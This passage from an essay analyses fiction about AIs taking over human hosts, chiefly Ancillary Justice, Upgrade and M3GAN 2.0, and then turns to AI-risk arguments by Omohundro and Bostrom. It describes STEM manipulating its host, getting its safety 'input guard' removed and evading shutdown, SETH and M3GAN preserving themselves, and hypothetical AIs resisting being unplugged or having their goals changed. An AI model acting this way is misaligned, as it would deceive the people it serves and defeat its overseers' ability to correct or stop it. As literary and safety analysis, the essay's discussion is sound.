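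Some people with damage to the front of the brain do have this problem. They reason well but can spend half an hour choosing between two dates for an appointment. But a machine might not need feelings to avoid it. A chess program, for example, scores each move and picks the highest. A ship could also make small decisions quickly without loving one of its lieutenants.

In Fantasy Book Review's *An interview with Ann Leckie*, Leckie points out that human bodies feel emotion and that a ship with ancillaries is partly made of human bodies. Its designers could either suppress those emotions or use them. Breq has also heard from ships whose emotions changed after human crews replaced their ancillaries. The love that *Justice of Toren* feels for Awn may therefore depend partly on the captives' own brains and hormones.

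She also admits that without emotion there would be no story. One Esk Nineteen might have carried out its last orders, but it wouldn't have cared what had happened.

### Who is to blame

Breq calls herself a weapon Mianaai used to expand her rule, and "in many ways her slave". Strange Horizons describes the ancillaries as "cybernetically enslaved". Both descriptions are fair, so an enslaved AI is occupying enslaved human bodies. Bourke (2016), in *The Politics of Justice Identity and Empire in Ann Leckie’s Ancillary Trilogy*, calls Breq both "a colonised body and a colonising one", and notes that she never tries to excuse her part in the empire's violence.

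Some citizens of the Radch defend ancillaries by arguing that having many bodies can't be so terrible, since Mianaai has many too. Breq answers that Mianaai's bodies are clones whose brains grew around their implants. The clones have never been anyone else, whereas each captive was a separate person before the ship took over their body.

But Breq has defended the conquests, arguing that the people who survived them ended up as happy citizens. In *Resisting the Empire*, Ibragimova (2021) compares her to real AI systems that learn prejudices from their training data, and argues that her years outside the empire let her outgrow its values. Ibragimova calls the ships superintelligences because their ethics aren't limited to their makers'. Superintelligence is more usually judged by ability. *Justice of Toren* has superhuman attention, but Mianaai can still outwit it, and Breq on her own is closer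 to a very experienced soldier.

Leckie began with the idea of a person who was a spaceship, not with a plan to write about empire. She told Bourke that at first she just thought it would be cool to write about, and then she tried to take it seriously. She borrowed details from Rome, such as the way the Radch absorbs the gods of the people it conquers. Readers who commented on the interview asked why such an empire wouldn't use robots. One suspected that ancillaries helped Mianaai control her ships, and another observed that conquest provides a ready-made supply of bodies.

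One ship in the sequels, *Sphene*, was built to use human bodies but goes on acquiring them without orders, so the empire isn't solely to blame. *Sphene* is an ancient ship, hidden in an abandoned system and hostile to Mianaai. Töyrylä (2020), in *I Might As Well Be Human. But I'm Not*, recounts that it has been buying frozen people, whom the Radch had meant to work on tea plantations, and turning them into new ancillaries.

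### Whose body it was

Strigan, a doctor on a remote planet, works out what Breq is and offers to bring back the person she used to be. Breq replies, "You can kill me, you mean." After nine chapters inside Breq's head, it is easy to take her side. Töyrylä argues that readers given such direct access to a narrator's mind have no need to ask whether she is conscious. This access leads readers to see Breq as a person, but it doesn't do the same for the captive whose body she occupies, because the captive never narrates.

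The captive does speak once, although many readers may not realise it. Late in the novel, Seivarden insists that Breq can't be One Esk, because no medic would have given One Esk a body with such a bad voice unless she wanted to annoy the lieutenants. So Breq's body is the one that called for help while Awn held it. The reviewer in Steelypips' *Leckie, Ann* was stunned to discover this, and someone who replied had missed it. Leckie confirmed to Slaughter that the body had been "very recently hooked up". Sympathy for Breq does hide the captive from some readers, but Seivarden's remark lets them identify her.

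They can't find out much more about her. Strigan guesses that the body is Ghaonish, and a jewelled Ghaonish mask hangs among the trophies on the ship's wall. Leckie has said that events would have gone differently if another ancillary had survived, and that the ship chose Nineteen deliberately, although it wasn't the closest to the shuttle. Leckie doesn't say why. The reason may be that Awn had held this body, or that something of the captive survived the surgery.

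### Tisarwat

In *Ancillary Sword*, Breq commands *Mercy of Kalr*, a ship with a human crew. Tisarwat, a new seventeen-year-old officer, comes aboard. She has bought herself lilac eyes and likes poetry but has no gift for it. Mianaai has secretly used implants to replace Tisarwat's mind with her own. Breq recognises Tisarwat's nausea and anxiety, and takes every drug that could relieve them out of the medical stores.

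Breq and the ship's medic take out the implants. The old Tisarwat doesn't come back, and the person who wakes up isn't Mianaai either, though she remembers some of what Mianaai knew. This supports Breq's answer to Strigan, because if removing the implants couldn't restore a girl who had lost her identity so recently, it probably wouldn't restore someone who had been an ancillary for twenty years.

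But Breq has done to the mind in Tisarwat's head what she accused Strigan of wanting to do to her. Breq has a better excuse, since Mianaai has thousands of other bodies and Breq has only one. Even so, as Bourke points out, other people have remade Tisarwat twice without her consent.

### Whether the AIs count

At the end of the first novel, Mianaai makes Breq a captain. Breq objects that she is neither a citizen nor human, and Mianaai answers, "You are if I say you are" (quoted by SuperSummary). Because Breq's status depends on Mianaai's word, Mianaai could presumably revoke it.

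In *Ancillary Mercy*, Breq finds a safer basis for the AIs' freedom. Tisarwat uses codes she remembers from being Mianaai to let a space station and several ships choose whose orders to follow. When Mianaai seizes the station, Breq declares the whole system a republic and its AIs a separate species. The Radch's treaty with the Presger, aliens whom even Mianaai fears, forbids "Significant" species from harming one another. Attacking the AIs might break the treaty, so Mianaai retreats, at least for now.

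Ibragimova notes that a species can be Significant without its members being persons, so Breq doesn't have to prove that a ship is a person. Bourke gives the principle less credit, observing that Breq's plan works only because the Presger are more powerful than Mianaai.

The ships still want ancillaries, even in the republic. Ibragimova thinks the republic will have to find a way to give the ships a full emotional life without hurting anyone. *Mercy of Kalr* misses its former ancillaries and has begun to speak through members of its human crew, but only those who are willing.

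## Upgrade: an implant that wants to be human

The ships in Leckie's novels occupy human bodies because the Radch built them to. STEM, the computer chip in Leigh Whannell's film *Upgrade* (2018), was designed to help a person move, but it wants to be human. It picks a man and arranges the attack that paralyzes him, so that he will need the implant. The man and the audience learn this only at the end.

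### Choosing Grey

The film takes place in 2046. Eron Keen, a young billionaire, invented STEM, which now controls him. Den of Geek's *Upgrade Ending Explained* says STEM blackmailed and abused Eron for years while helping him build his company. STEM chooses the body of Grey Trace, a mechanic who restores old cars and dislikes newer technology. Bonney's *Upgrading Our Views* says STEM picks Grey because he has no computer implants.

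Grey and his wife, Asha, return a car to Eron, who shows them the chip. On the way home their self-driving car malfunctions and crashes. Four men hired by Eron on STEM's orders kill Asha and shoot Grey in the neck, severing his spinal cord. Months later Grey is paralysed and in his mother's care, the police have failed to identify the attackers, and he has tried to kill himself. Eron then offers him STEM as a cure.

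Grey reluctantly agrees to the operation. Nobody forces him, but he doesn't know that STEM caused his injury, or that the medical device he is accepting is also another mind. Eron makes him sign a non-disclosure agreement and pretend that he still can't walk, so he has already promised to keep the device secret when it starts talking to him.

### One fight at a time

STEM first speaks while Grey is watching drone footage of the murder. It quickly identifies one of the attackers, Serk Brantner. According to the film's explanation, which Bonney quotes, STEM serves Grey's brain by carrying out its commands. It talks to him by sending sound waves to his eardrums, and it can hear him only if he speaks aloud, because it doesn't exactly read his mind.

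Grey breaks into Serk's home, and Serk comes back and beats him. bobcanada92 (2018) recounts that STEM asks for permission to take over Grey's body temporarily, and Grey quickly agrees. STEM kills Serk with his own knife, then returns control to Grey, who vomits at what he has just done. STEM controls Grey only from the neck down in this fight, so, as Bonney notices, Grey has to move his own head out of the way.

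Grey's permission is very limited. It covers a single emergency, and STEM gives up control as soon as the emergency is over, telling him, "You now have full control again, Grey" (quoted by Movie Mistakes). An untrustworthy assistant that needed his permission again next time would also do this, so Grey learns very little about whether he can trust STEM.

"Full control" is also an exaggeration. Grey's spinal cord is still severed, and he moves only because STEM passes on his commands. Logan Marshall-Green plays Grey with a slouch before the operation and perfect posture after it, so STEM's influence is visible even when Grey is supposed to be in charge. Whannell said in Chicago Film's *Leigh Whannell Upgrade-s Movie Season with Inventive New Picture* that he hoped viewers could follow the change through the film.

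Grey next allows STEM to go further. He finds another of the attackers, Tolan, in a bar and overpowers him, but can't make him talk. STEM offers to persuade him. Grey lets it torture Tolan, who gives up the ringleader's name, Fisk, and dies. Den of Geek points out that Serk's death could pass for self-defence, but Tolan was no longer a threat.

Psychologists have found that people who grant a small request are often readier to grant a larger one later. Each thing Grey allows STEM to do also has consequences that make the next harder to refuse. Once Serk is dead, Grey can't go to the police without confessing to a killing. Serk was also Fisk's brother, so Fisk now has a personal reason to come after Grey, and STEM will soon use that as an argument for carrying on.

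### Removing the guard

As Grey leaves the bar, he stumbles. STEM tells him that Eron is trying to shut it down remotely and directs him to a hacker named Jamie. Jamie removes STEM's "input guard", the safeguard that had stopped it from moving Grey without his permission.

Grey agrees to the hack because he doesn't want to be paralysed again. He finds out only afterwards that the hack has ended his ability to refuse STEM. TV Tropes treats STEM's shutdown as real and the hack as its escape from Eron's control. But Grey couldn't have checked whether the shutdown was real, because his evidence is what STEM tells him and the failure of his legs, which STEM operates. He makes his most important decision in a hurry, on the advice of STEM, which stands to gain from it.

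When Grey wants to give up the hunt, STEM first reasons with him, saying, probably correctly, that Fisk will track them down and kill them. Then it reveals that it no longer needs his agreement. Bonney includes a still of Grey lying in bed while STEM refuses to let him move. STEM drives him to Fisk, and on the way it makes an automated car crash into Cortez, the detective following them.

STEM has been planning this for years and can outthink everyone around it, but it still needs Grey's help to beat Fisk. Fisk has implants of his own and moves faster than STEM can make Grey move. Grey taunts Fisk about his dead brother, which gives STEM the upper hand, and STEM kills Fisk.

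Before he dies, Fisk tells Grey that his job was to paralyse Grey so that Grey could receive the implant. Messages on Fisk's phone point to Eron. Grey goes to Eron's house, killing the staff who get in his way, and Cortez stops him at gunpoint. Eron confesses that he was following STEM's orders and that STEM wants to become human. STEM kills Eron and turns on Cortez. Grey fights for control of his arm, stabs himself in the hand, and appears to shoot himself.

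### The dream

In *Upgrade*, the strain breaks Grey's mind, as STEM intended, and he stops competing for control of his body. He imagines waking in hospital, able to move, with Asha beside him saying he has been unconscious for two days since their car crashed. His body is still in Eron's house, where STEM is using his mouth to explain to Cortez what has happened. "All I needed was for his mind to break," it says (quoted in Zinos-Amaro 2018). STEM then kills Cortez and walks out.

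Nobody asks Grey whether he wants the dream, and earlier in the film he would have refused it. Den of Geek describes a scene in which he sneers at a parlour full of people lost in virtual reality. According to TV Tropes, the idea that a fake world is less painful than the real one recurs through the film. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought people would have good reason not to plug into a machine that could give them any experience they liked, partly because they want to do things and not just feel as if they had. Grey wanted his wife back, but the dream gives him only the experience of being with her.

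Accounts of the film leave it unclear who made the dream. TV Tropes describes it as a trick STEM plays on Grey. Zinos-Amaro agrees, and regards an earlier vision of Asha in hospital as STEM's test run. But STEM's own explanation also fits a mind that retreated by itself once it broke. If STEM did make the dream, it had a practical reason to make it pleasant, because Grey had just shown that he could still fight back, and he would have no reason to try to wake up if he believed his wife was alive. The dream could also have been a small kindness, though nothing else STEM does to Grey supports this.

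At first Grey, much like Doyle's Gilroy, watches his hands do things that horrify him. By the end he is closer to one of Leckie's ancillaries, except that his own mind survives. He still has his memories and his love for Asha, but he has no way to find out where he is.

### Why be human

According to Den of Geek, STEM wants Eron dead so that he can't report on it or make a second STEM, wants to kill the men he hired because they could lead someone back to it, and wants to break Grey's mind. These are all instrumental goals that would be pointless if STEM were content to stay on a chip.

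Unlike the Puppet Master, which wanted offspring, STEM wants to prevent a second STEM. It treats a possible equal as a threat, because a second STEM might know how it thinks and could be the one thing able to stop it.

It is harder to say whether being human is STEM's final goal or a means to something else, but it looks like a final goal. A body would let STEM escape Eron's remote control, but so would killing Eron. STEM was already running the billionaire's life and company without a body, and it can crash cars from a distance. Taking over Grey's body gives it hands, but it can now be injured, and Grey's mother knows about the implant. If STEM only wanted power or safety, it would have little reason to accept those risks.

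The film never explains why STEM wants to be human. STEM doesn't seem to admire people or understand them well. In an exchange that Movie Mistakes quotes, it tells Grey that it makes no sense for humans to "deliberately malfunction". Grey answers that STEM's memories are ones and zeros, while people's are full of every mistake they ever made. STEM may want to be something it misunderstands. It gets a human body, but it has killed or deceived everyone who might have shown it what else being human involves.

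Bonney notes that nobody knows what STEM plans next. It might take more hosts, or it might live quietly as a man. Plans for a television sequel, reported in 2020, gave an evolved STEM a new host and had the government use it to fight crime. If STEM would leave Grey for someone else, then even the body it worked so hard to get was only a means to some other end.

### Holes in the plan

Critics have found STEM's plan too complicated. Den of Geek asks why STEM, if it could make Eron arrange a murder, didn't make him install it without Grey's permission. That would have saved it a trip to a hacker. The ending partly answers this. Grey can still resist after the guard is gone, so STEM also needed to break him, and the hunt for the killers did that. But Grey was already close to breaking before the operation, when he tried to kill himself, and STEM gave him a reason to live by letting him walk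 again and giving him a list of names.

Den of Geek also asks why Eron, who was terrified of STEM, didn't "accidentally" damage the chip while it was on the operating table. Perhaps he thought STEM had copies, or other ways to punish him. The film doesn't explain this, and Den of Geek considers it less clever than its makers think.

Zinos-Amaro likes the film much more, but objects that Grey shouldn't have to talk aloud to something wired into his nervous system. He thinks the rule exists for the jokes and so that someone can later trace Grey through a recording of him confirming the hacker's address. The ending makes the rule odder, because STEM can apparently fill Grey's brain with a convincing illusion of a hospital and his wife, yet couldn't pick up a simple sentence from it. The input guard may have limited STEM until the hack, or STEM may have been able to read his thoughts all along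 and found it useful for him to believe otherwise.

His other complaint is that the final revelation weakens the characters. Once viewers learn that STEM was coercing Eron, Eron's apparent motive turns out not to be his own, and the critic finds Asha more of a prop than a person. The complaint holds for Eron, who is less interesting as a puppet than he was as a villain. It is less true of Grey, because STEM mostly works by giving him chances to do what he already wants, and he wanted revenge before he first heard its voice.

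### Alexa and the video store

Whannell told Chicago Film that he was trying to "milk anxieties out of this Alexa-driven world". His daughter thought it normal to ask Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, for the *Frozen* soundtrack, and she saw it as another person in the family. STEM begins in a similar role, as a calm voice that answers questions and does as Grey asks, and he gets used to it before he has any reason to fear it.

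The rest came largely from films Whannell had loved growing up. He watched *The Terminator* (1984) "religiously" to learn how a low-budget film could show a future in small pieces, and he also named *RoboCop*, *Videodrome* and *The Thing* as inspirations. In *The Thing*, an alien imitates the people it kills so well that their colleagues can't tell who is still human. The Conversation's review places *Upgrade* among the revenge stories of the 1980s, but contrasts it with older films about human-machine hybrids, which made a spectacle of the robot body, because Whannell hides the machinery inside. The review also compares the film to *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the soft-spoken computer HAL kills astronauts, though HAL's crew, unlike someone with an implant, could try to move away from it.

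### An implant that wants to feel

STEM never says what it hopes to enjoy about having a body, unlike the implant in *A Heavenly Host*, a short story published in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM in February 2025. The story is by David Studebaker, according to researchr's *Journal*, an index of the magazine's contents.

Casmir Eppser, a researcher with terminal pancreatic cancer, volunteers to have an AI implanted in his brain. He expects a brilliant, obedient problem solver. The AI, which calls itself CasPlus, turns out to have a personality and a taste for bad puns. It starts correcting his questions, and he begins to wonder which of them is the teacher. Then his leg steps the wrong way, and his hand picks up a book when he reaches for the remote control. He blames the cancer until he checks CasPlus's work and finds that it has been studying how people control their muscles.

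CasPlus doesn't ask permission for any of this. When Casmir asks why, it replies that as a digital being it has never been able to move, touch or feel, and that he has given it a world of sensations it "could only imagine".

This motive is more specific than STEM's, and it explains why the AI would want a person rather than a robot. A robot's sensors could detect that a cup was hot, but the AI would need human nerves to know what heat is like for a human. It is less clear why the AI would want to know this. CasPlus has never had a sense of touch to miss, and like the Puppet Master it has no evolutionary history to give it such a wish. It could just be curious, which would suit a mind built to do research.

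Casmir takes the loss of his body calmly. He says he might feel imprisoned if it weren't failing so fast, and he carries on with his notes. As he is dying, CasPlus tells him how to think and what to think about, without saying why, and he follows the instructions exactly. His body slumps to the floor, and he finds himself conscious inside the chip, where CasPlus welcomes him as a friend.

The rescue is the best evidence that CasPlus values Casmir. By then the body is finished and can't give it any more sensations, so it gains nothing from saving him except his company. STEM and CasPlus both end up with a man living in a place that isn't his body, but Casmir knows where he is and is delighted to have a new line of research. The story doesn't consider what happens if he stops being delighted, though he now lives in CasPlus's home and has no obvious way to leave.

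### M3GAN 2.0: asking to drive

In *M3GAN 2.0* (2025), directed by Gerard Johnstone, the AI borrows a woman's body and then gives it back. BFI's *M3GAN 2.0* lists *Upgrade* among the films that the body-sharing fight borrows from. Gemma, an engineer, built the robot M3GAN to protect her niece Cady, and in the first film it killed four people and a dog. In the sequel Gemma rebuilds it to fight a military robot called AMELIA. Williams, Kearns and Owens (2025) point out in *M3GAN 2.0* that she also limits its ability to cause harm. M3GAN resents the chip she has put in its head.

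Christian, a campaigner against AI who has secretly been controlling AMELIA, soon straps Gemma to a chair and has an implant put in her brain to make her easier to deal with. He doesn't know that M3GAN has copied itself into the implant. Gemma hears its voice telling her to think her answers instead of speaking. A guard is coming to sedate them.

In the dialogue given by Scraps from the Loft's *M3GAN 2.0 (2025)*, M3GAN asks Gemma, "You want me to drive?" Gemma says no, then gasps and says yes. M3GAN deals with the guard. When Gemma asks for control back, M3GAN jokes about how much she enjoyed it before they go to find Cady. In a later fight, M3GAN seems to offer Gemma a guard to handle on her own, then has to tell her to save some for the others.

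Gemma, like Grey, agrees to give up control of her body under pressure, with an attacker in the room. Unlike STEM, M3GAN didn't create the emergency. But it had entered her head without asking, so she could only choose whether to let it take control.

M3GAN also has less reason to stay in its host. Johnstone explained in USA Today's *'M3GAN 2.0' ending explained* that M3GAN believes it will fragment if it goes too long without a physical form. So it wants a body at least as badly as STEM does, but it wants one that it recognises as its own, and won't even change its face to avoid attention. Gemma is safe because her body doesn't meet that need. When M3GAN has to face AMELIA, it leaves Gemma and returns to its damaged robot shell.

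M3GAN then destroys itself to stop AMELIA, which by then has a mind of its own and has joined with an older, far more powerful AI. Williams and colleagues read the film as a story of humans and AI improving each other, and they credit much of Gemma's new optimism to this sacrifice. Gemma later tells policymakers that people need to set AI a better example. M3GAN then appears on her computer and reveals that it had made a backup of itself.

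## What the AIs in these stories want, and how they regard their hosts

In *M3GAN 2.0*, Gemma gets her body back because M3GAN prefers a different one. Hosts in the seven main works rarely fare as well. The table has two rows for *A Fire Upon the Deep* because the novel's two Powers treat people differently.

| Work | Way in | Consent | The AI's motive | Its regard for the host | What is left of the person |
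|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VALIS* | Light or text, through the eyes | Nobody asks Fat | To repair a mind that includes everyone | A faulty part of itself | Fat, healed for two days |
| *Count Zero* | Ritual for Jackie, biosoft in Angie's brain | Jackie's religion invites it; Angie has no say | Obscure, but includes acting in the physical world | A "horse", sometimes a partner in a deal | Angie keeps her own mind |
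| *A Fire Upon the Deep*: the Blight | Remote takeover, or controls hidden in the skrodes | None | To find an escaped enemy and spread | A body to operate | Usually a puppet |
| *A Fire Upon the Deep*: Old One | Rebuilds Pham, then packs itself into his mind | None | Information, then the Blight's destruction | A tool, perhaps a valued one | A man unsure which thoughts are his |
| *Ghost in the Shell* (1995) | A direct link between minds | Yes, with snipers aiming at her | To have offspring and die | A partner | A new being with both sets of memories |
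| *Deus Ex* | A merger at Area 51 | The player decides for Denton | To govern with human understanding | The half it lacks | Unclear; in the sequel, a kind of coma |
| *Ancillary Justice* | Surgery and an implant | None, from captive or AI | None at first; the Radch built it this way | Equipment with an annoying voice | A body, and possibly something more |
| *Upgrade* | A spinal implant | Yes to the chip, no to the takeover | To be human | A body to take and a mind to break | Grey, in a dream |

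Only the Puppet Master and Helios ask the host first, and both want the host's mind. STEM and the Blight need only a body, so the host's mind is an obstacle. Old One needs an agent with some judgement, and Pham keeps enough of himself to argue with the people around him. What an AI needs from people seems to predict their fate better than its feelings about them do. CasPlus is an exception, since it rescues Casmir when his body is no longer useful to it.

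Wanting the mind doesn't guarantee that the AI will ask, though. VALIS wants the memories that people carry and never asks for them.

### What the stories take for granted

Nearly all these AIs lack something that a human has, such as understanding for Helios or hands for a loa. TV Tropes notes that an AI in a human body often feels emotion for the first time, which may make it kinder or destroy it. In the *Star Trek: Voyager* episode "Body and Soul", the ship's Doctor, a computer program, hides in a crewmate's body and uses it to overeat and get drunk.

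Matthews describes a sadder case from Adrian Tchaikovsky's *Children of Ruin* (2019). Avrana Kern, a computer running the uploaded personality of a domineering woman, realises that she no longer feels real surprise or delight. She devotes more and more of her capacity to recovering those feelings. Connecting to a human finally triggers her old emotional memories, and she welcomes them even though they conflict with her new, rational self.

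Leckie's ship doesn't fit this pattern. It never went looking for anything in a human body, and when Breq is left with only one, she experiences the change as a kind of blindness. Sidra, in Becky Chambers's *A Closed and Common Orbit* (2016), also experiences having a body mostly as a loss. She was designed to run a ship, with cameras in every corner. In an artificial human body she can see only a narrow cone in front of her, and she feels trapped.

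The stories also tend to assume that the AI is a single self that can move into a host. STEM is the clearest example, because it is the only one of its kind and intends to remain so. But the loa are pieces of a mind that broke up, Helios is two AIs joined together, and only part of Old One ends up in Pham. The bodies of *Justice of Toren* don't always agree with each other. One of them shot Awn while One Esk was distraught elsewhere on board, and it is hard to say what the ship wanted at that moment.

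Some of these stories assume that the AI deals with people as individuals. STEM picks Grey, and the Puppet Master has been watching Kusanagi. The Blight, however, takes whole populations, and a Radchaai medic will thaw another captive if the first one fails. In "The Grid", an episode of the revived television series *The Outer Limits*, a computer designed to send messages straight to soldiers' brains spends several years taking over almost everyone in a small town. Yet even this computer, according to TV Tropes, uses several of the townspeople to hold a conversation with a visitor who is investigating his brother's death.

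Most of these AIs can explain themselves, and the Puppet Master and Helios do so at length. The godshatter explains nothing to Pham. STEM tells Cortez in detail how it broke Grey, but not why it wanted to be human.

Stanisław Lem went much further in *Solaris* (1961), though the mind in his novel is a planet's ocean, not a machine. In Matthews's account, it reads the memories of the scientists studying it and sends each of them a replica of someone from their past. It has clearly noticed them, but they learn almost nothing about it and never find out what the replicas are for. One passage raises the question of what contact could mean if no exchange of knowledge or ideas is possible.

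### Hosts who are only a means

The main works might give too flattering a picture, because a writer who spends a whole novel or film on an AI and its host will probably make their relationship interesting. We should also look at some cases in which the host hardly matters.

In the *Matrix* films, machines keep most of humanity in a simulated world. In *The Matrix Reloaded* (2003), Agent Smith, a program that used to police that world, copies himself over a man named Bane and enters the real world in Bane's body. This access is all he wants from Bane. TV Tropes reports that the body repulses him and that he tolerates it only because he hates the hero, Neo, so much. In the next film, according to TV Tropes' *YMMV / The Matrix Revolutions*, he gives a speech about the "suffocating cloud" of being in the body.

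SETH, the computer in *Universal Soldier: The Return* (1999), runs a military programme of enhanced soldiers and rebels when it learns that budget cuts will end the programme. Its hardware can't leave the building, so it moves into one of the soldiers, which also makes it harder to shut down. The host may have had no say, since Theme Ontology's *Universal Soldier* describes the programme as recycling men who died in battle.

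SETH needed a way out of the building, but it also seems to have wanted a body and a family. "When I was a machine, I yearned to be a man," it says, in a line that Movie Mistakes quotes, and it adds that it is now better than both. It later decides to kill the hero and raise his daughter as its own.

SHODAN, the villain of the *System Shock* games, is more consistent. In *System Shock 2* (1999), she tells the player that his implants are "the only beauty in that meat you call a body", in a speech quoted on the game's Steam page. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *System Shock* entry, she had him enhanced as a weapon against the Many, a hive mind descended from her own experiments. Rock Paper Shotgun's *The Girl Who Wanted to Be God* (2009) describes him as just one of her various schemes.

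The player eventually destroys SHODAN. Then a crew member named Rebecca Siddons, who has escaped in a pod with her fiancé, turns out to be SHODAN. TV Tropes traces this to an implant that Siddons found earlier in the game, while System Shock Wiki's *Rebecca Siddons* says only that it "somehow" happened and that nobody knows what became of Siddons. SHODAN seems to have been interested in Siddons only because she was in the right escape pod. The lead designer, Ken Levine, has said that the finished scene didn't match what his team had written, and that they had to add material to make it fit. SHODAN's motive may be thin partly because nobody had planned for her to need one.

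Several other AIs on the TV Tropes list use bodies to get around their own programming. In the webcomic *Schlock Mercenary*, an AI called Petey clones new bodies, which belong to nobody else, to escape a loyalty that his makers hardwired into him. In the game *Luminous Avenger iX 2*, Mother has orders to protect humanity and possesses a character named Kohaku so that she can disobey them.

These cases suggest that the main works make the AI's interest in its host look more personal than it often is. But even the minor AIs are rarely indifferent to people or treat a human body as just a tool. Smith loathes people, and SETH envies them. The list can't show how common indifferent AIs are in fiction, because fans add the cases they remember, and they probably remember the AIs with strong feelings.

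### Possession stories and love stories

Some of these motives may come from the kinds of story writers were already telling. The film scholar Carol Clover argued in *Men, Women, and Chain Saws* that body horror is essentially a secular version of the demon possession film, and the blog My Horrific Life offers *Upgrade* as an example. Inverse also describes *Upgrade* as a film about possession, with a warning that technology could supplant the soul. The Solute's *Miller's 2018 Double Features* pairs it with *Hereditary*, a horror film of the same year about a family and a demon, because the main character in each opens up to the thing that takes over.

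Film demons usually want a particular person and need to be let in. The same is true of STEM, the AI in *Upgrade*, and Grey gradually gives it more control. A simpler plan might have got STEM a body sooner, but then Grey would have had no part in his own downfall.

The mergers have more in common with love stories. The Puppet Master proposes a union and wants children. Kusanagi wonders, as people sometimes do before a wedding, whether she will still be herself afterwards, and also whether the other party is getting the better deal. Helios rejects a billionaire and chooses to merge with Denton. In the *Aeon 14* novels, according to TV Tropes, a warship's AI named Corsia falls in love with her human captain and has an organic body grown for herself that can bear children. The AI asks the human first in the mergers but not in most of the possessions, perhaps because a proposal needs somebody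 who could refuse it.

### Someone who can speak

An AI character needs to speak, whether it is a villain or a partner. Matthews finds that fictional AIs usually need some sort of body, and suggests that their inner world might otherwise be hard to describe. Even writers who want a mind to seem strange have to give the reader something familiar. He also suggests that the body may serve the AI characters more than the reader, because they have to act on the world and meet other people in it. The two explanations are compatible, and a human host serves both purposes.

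One of his examples shows that making a mind stranger also makes it harder for other characters to talk with. The Weaver in China Miéville's *Perdido Street Station* is a giant spider that cares about making patterns more beautiful, and its speech drifts in and out of sense. Miéville can make this frightening and funny for a few pages at a time, but a character could hardly ask the Weaver for a guarantee, as Kusanagi does in her story.

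On screen, possession also lets one actor play two minds. In *Upgrade*, STEM takes control of Grey's body, and Logan Marshall-Green has to look terrified while he fights. The Austin Chronicle (2018) called this "physical poetry". Ian Bliss, who plays Bane, imitates Hugo Weaving, who plays Smith, so the audience can hear that Smith is controlling Bane. Using an actor also costs much less than building a robot. These advantages can't explain why Vinge and Leckie used possession in their novels, because they apply only to film.

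The simplest explanation, which also covers the novels, is that readers follow people, so the people have to matter to the plot. An AI that had no use for them would leave the author little to write about. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this sort of distortion "good-story bias". Vinge's galaxy contains plenty of Powers that take no interest in humans, but they barely appear in the book.

### Whether the stories are about AI at all

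A critic might object that these stories are no guide to an AI's likely motives, because they are about human concerns. The Conversation's review of *Upgrade* applies the philosopher Paul Virilio's idea that inventing a technology also invents its accident, as the car brought the car crash. According to the review, nearly all science fiction follows this pattern, with technologies designed for control going wrong.

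Many of the hosts fit this kind of reading. Grey and Casmir lost control of their bodies before any AI took over, and they depend on a device they can't inspect. Leckie's captives belong to a story about what an empire does to the people it conquers. If *Upgrade* is about a man who keeps agreeing to things because a helpful product asks politely, STEM's wish to be human hardly needs explaining.

Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, makes the general case against reading fiction as a forecast. In Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a country destroys 271 years' worth of inventions for fear that machines will evolve and take over. Butler explained in a later preface that he was mocking a misleading analogy, but Alan Turing cited the novel in 1951 when he predicted that machines would eventually take control. Heffernan reads Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.*, the play that introduced the word "robot",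 as an attack on factory owners who want the cheapest possible labour. She thinks the AI industry's fear of rogue machines is a displacement that lets it avoid responsibility for the damage it does to society and the environment.

She is persuasive about Butler and Čapek, and several later writers' comments on their own work support her. Whannell was thinking about Alexa, Dick was thinking about God, and Leckie liked the idea of a person who was also a spaceship. Vinge fits her argument less well, because he wrote a nonfiction forecast of superhuman minds as well as a novel about them.

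Her argument also shows less about Turing than she suggests. In the passage she quotes, Turing mentions *Erewhon* only after giving two reasons of his own, which Butler's joke doesn't rebut: thinking machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other.

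## Would a real superintelligence want a human host?

Turing had his own reasons for expecting machines to take control, but many people start from fiction when they think about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, complained about this in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). When he raised the subject, more than half the time the first thing people mentioned was *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. They knew the stories were invented, but cited them as if someone really had built a very smart AI and it had started a nuclear war.

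One of his examples, the Borg in *Star Trek*, comes close to the stories about hosts. The Borg are cold, heavy-footed people with machinery in their bodies and brains. Journalists who hear about brain-computer interfaces, which carry signals between a brain and a computer, wonder whether the future will contain Borg, but they don't ask how anyone could know that such a device makes people less kind.

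Yudkowsky thinks even carefully written stories mislead. A novelist has to pick one outcome and fill in the details, while a forecaster can assign probabilities to several. Someone who asks whether AIs will put us in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, is considering one specific possibility out of a huge number only because the film depicted it.

Yudkowsky once made the mistake of treating fiction as evidence himself. Someone had argued that brain-computer interfaces wouldn't add much to intelligence, because Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending the abilities of a fictional character.

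He still gives Vinge's choice some weight, since it may reflect what Vinge really expected. A motive in a story could also be right if an argument for it holds up without the story. So it helps to start with arguments about AI's goals that don't depend on fiction.

### A chess robot and the digits of pi

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, posted *The Basic AI Drives* in 2007 and published it the next year. He argued that advanced AIs of any design would tend to protect themselves, gather resources and preserve their goals, unless their makers took specific steps to prevent these tendencies, which he called drives.

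In a talk about the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro imagined a robot that cares only about chess. If someone unplugs it, it will play no more games, so it has a reason to stop them. More computers would help it play better, so it has a reason to break into other machines and copy itself onto them. If someone changed its goal, its future self would no longer care about chess, so it has a reason to prevent that too. He said the robot would behave like a human sociopath obsessed with chess, but his argument doesn't require it to feel fear or greed.

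Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He defines intelligence as skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. Suppose a superintelligence's only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It might understand people perfectly, including why they find this goal dull. But knowing that they find it dull wouldn't help it calculate more digits, so it would have no reason to change its goal.

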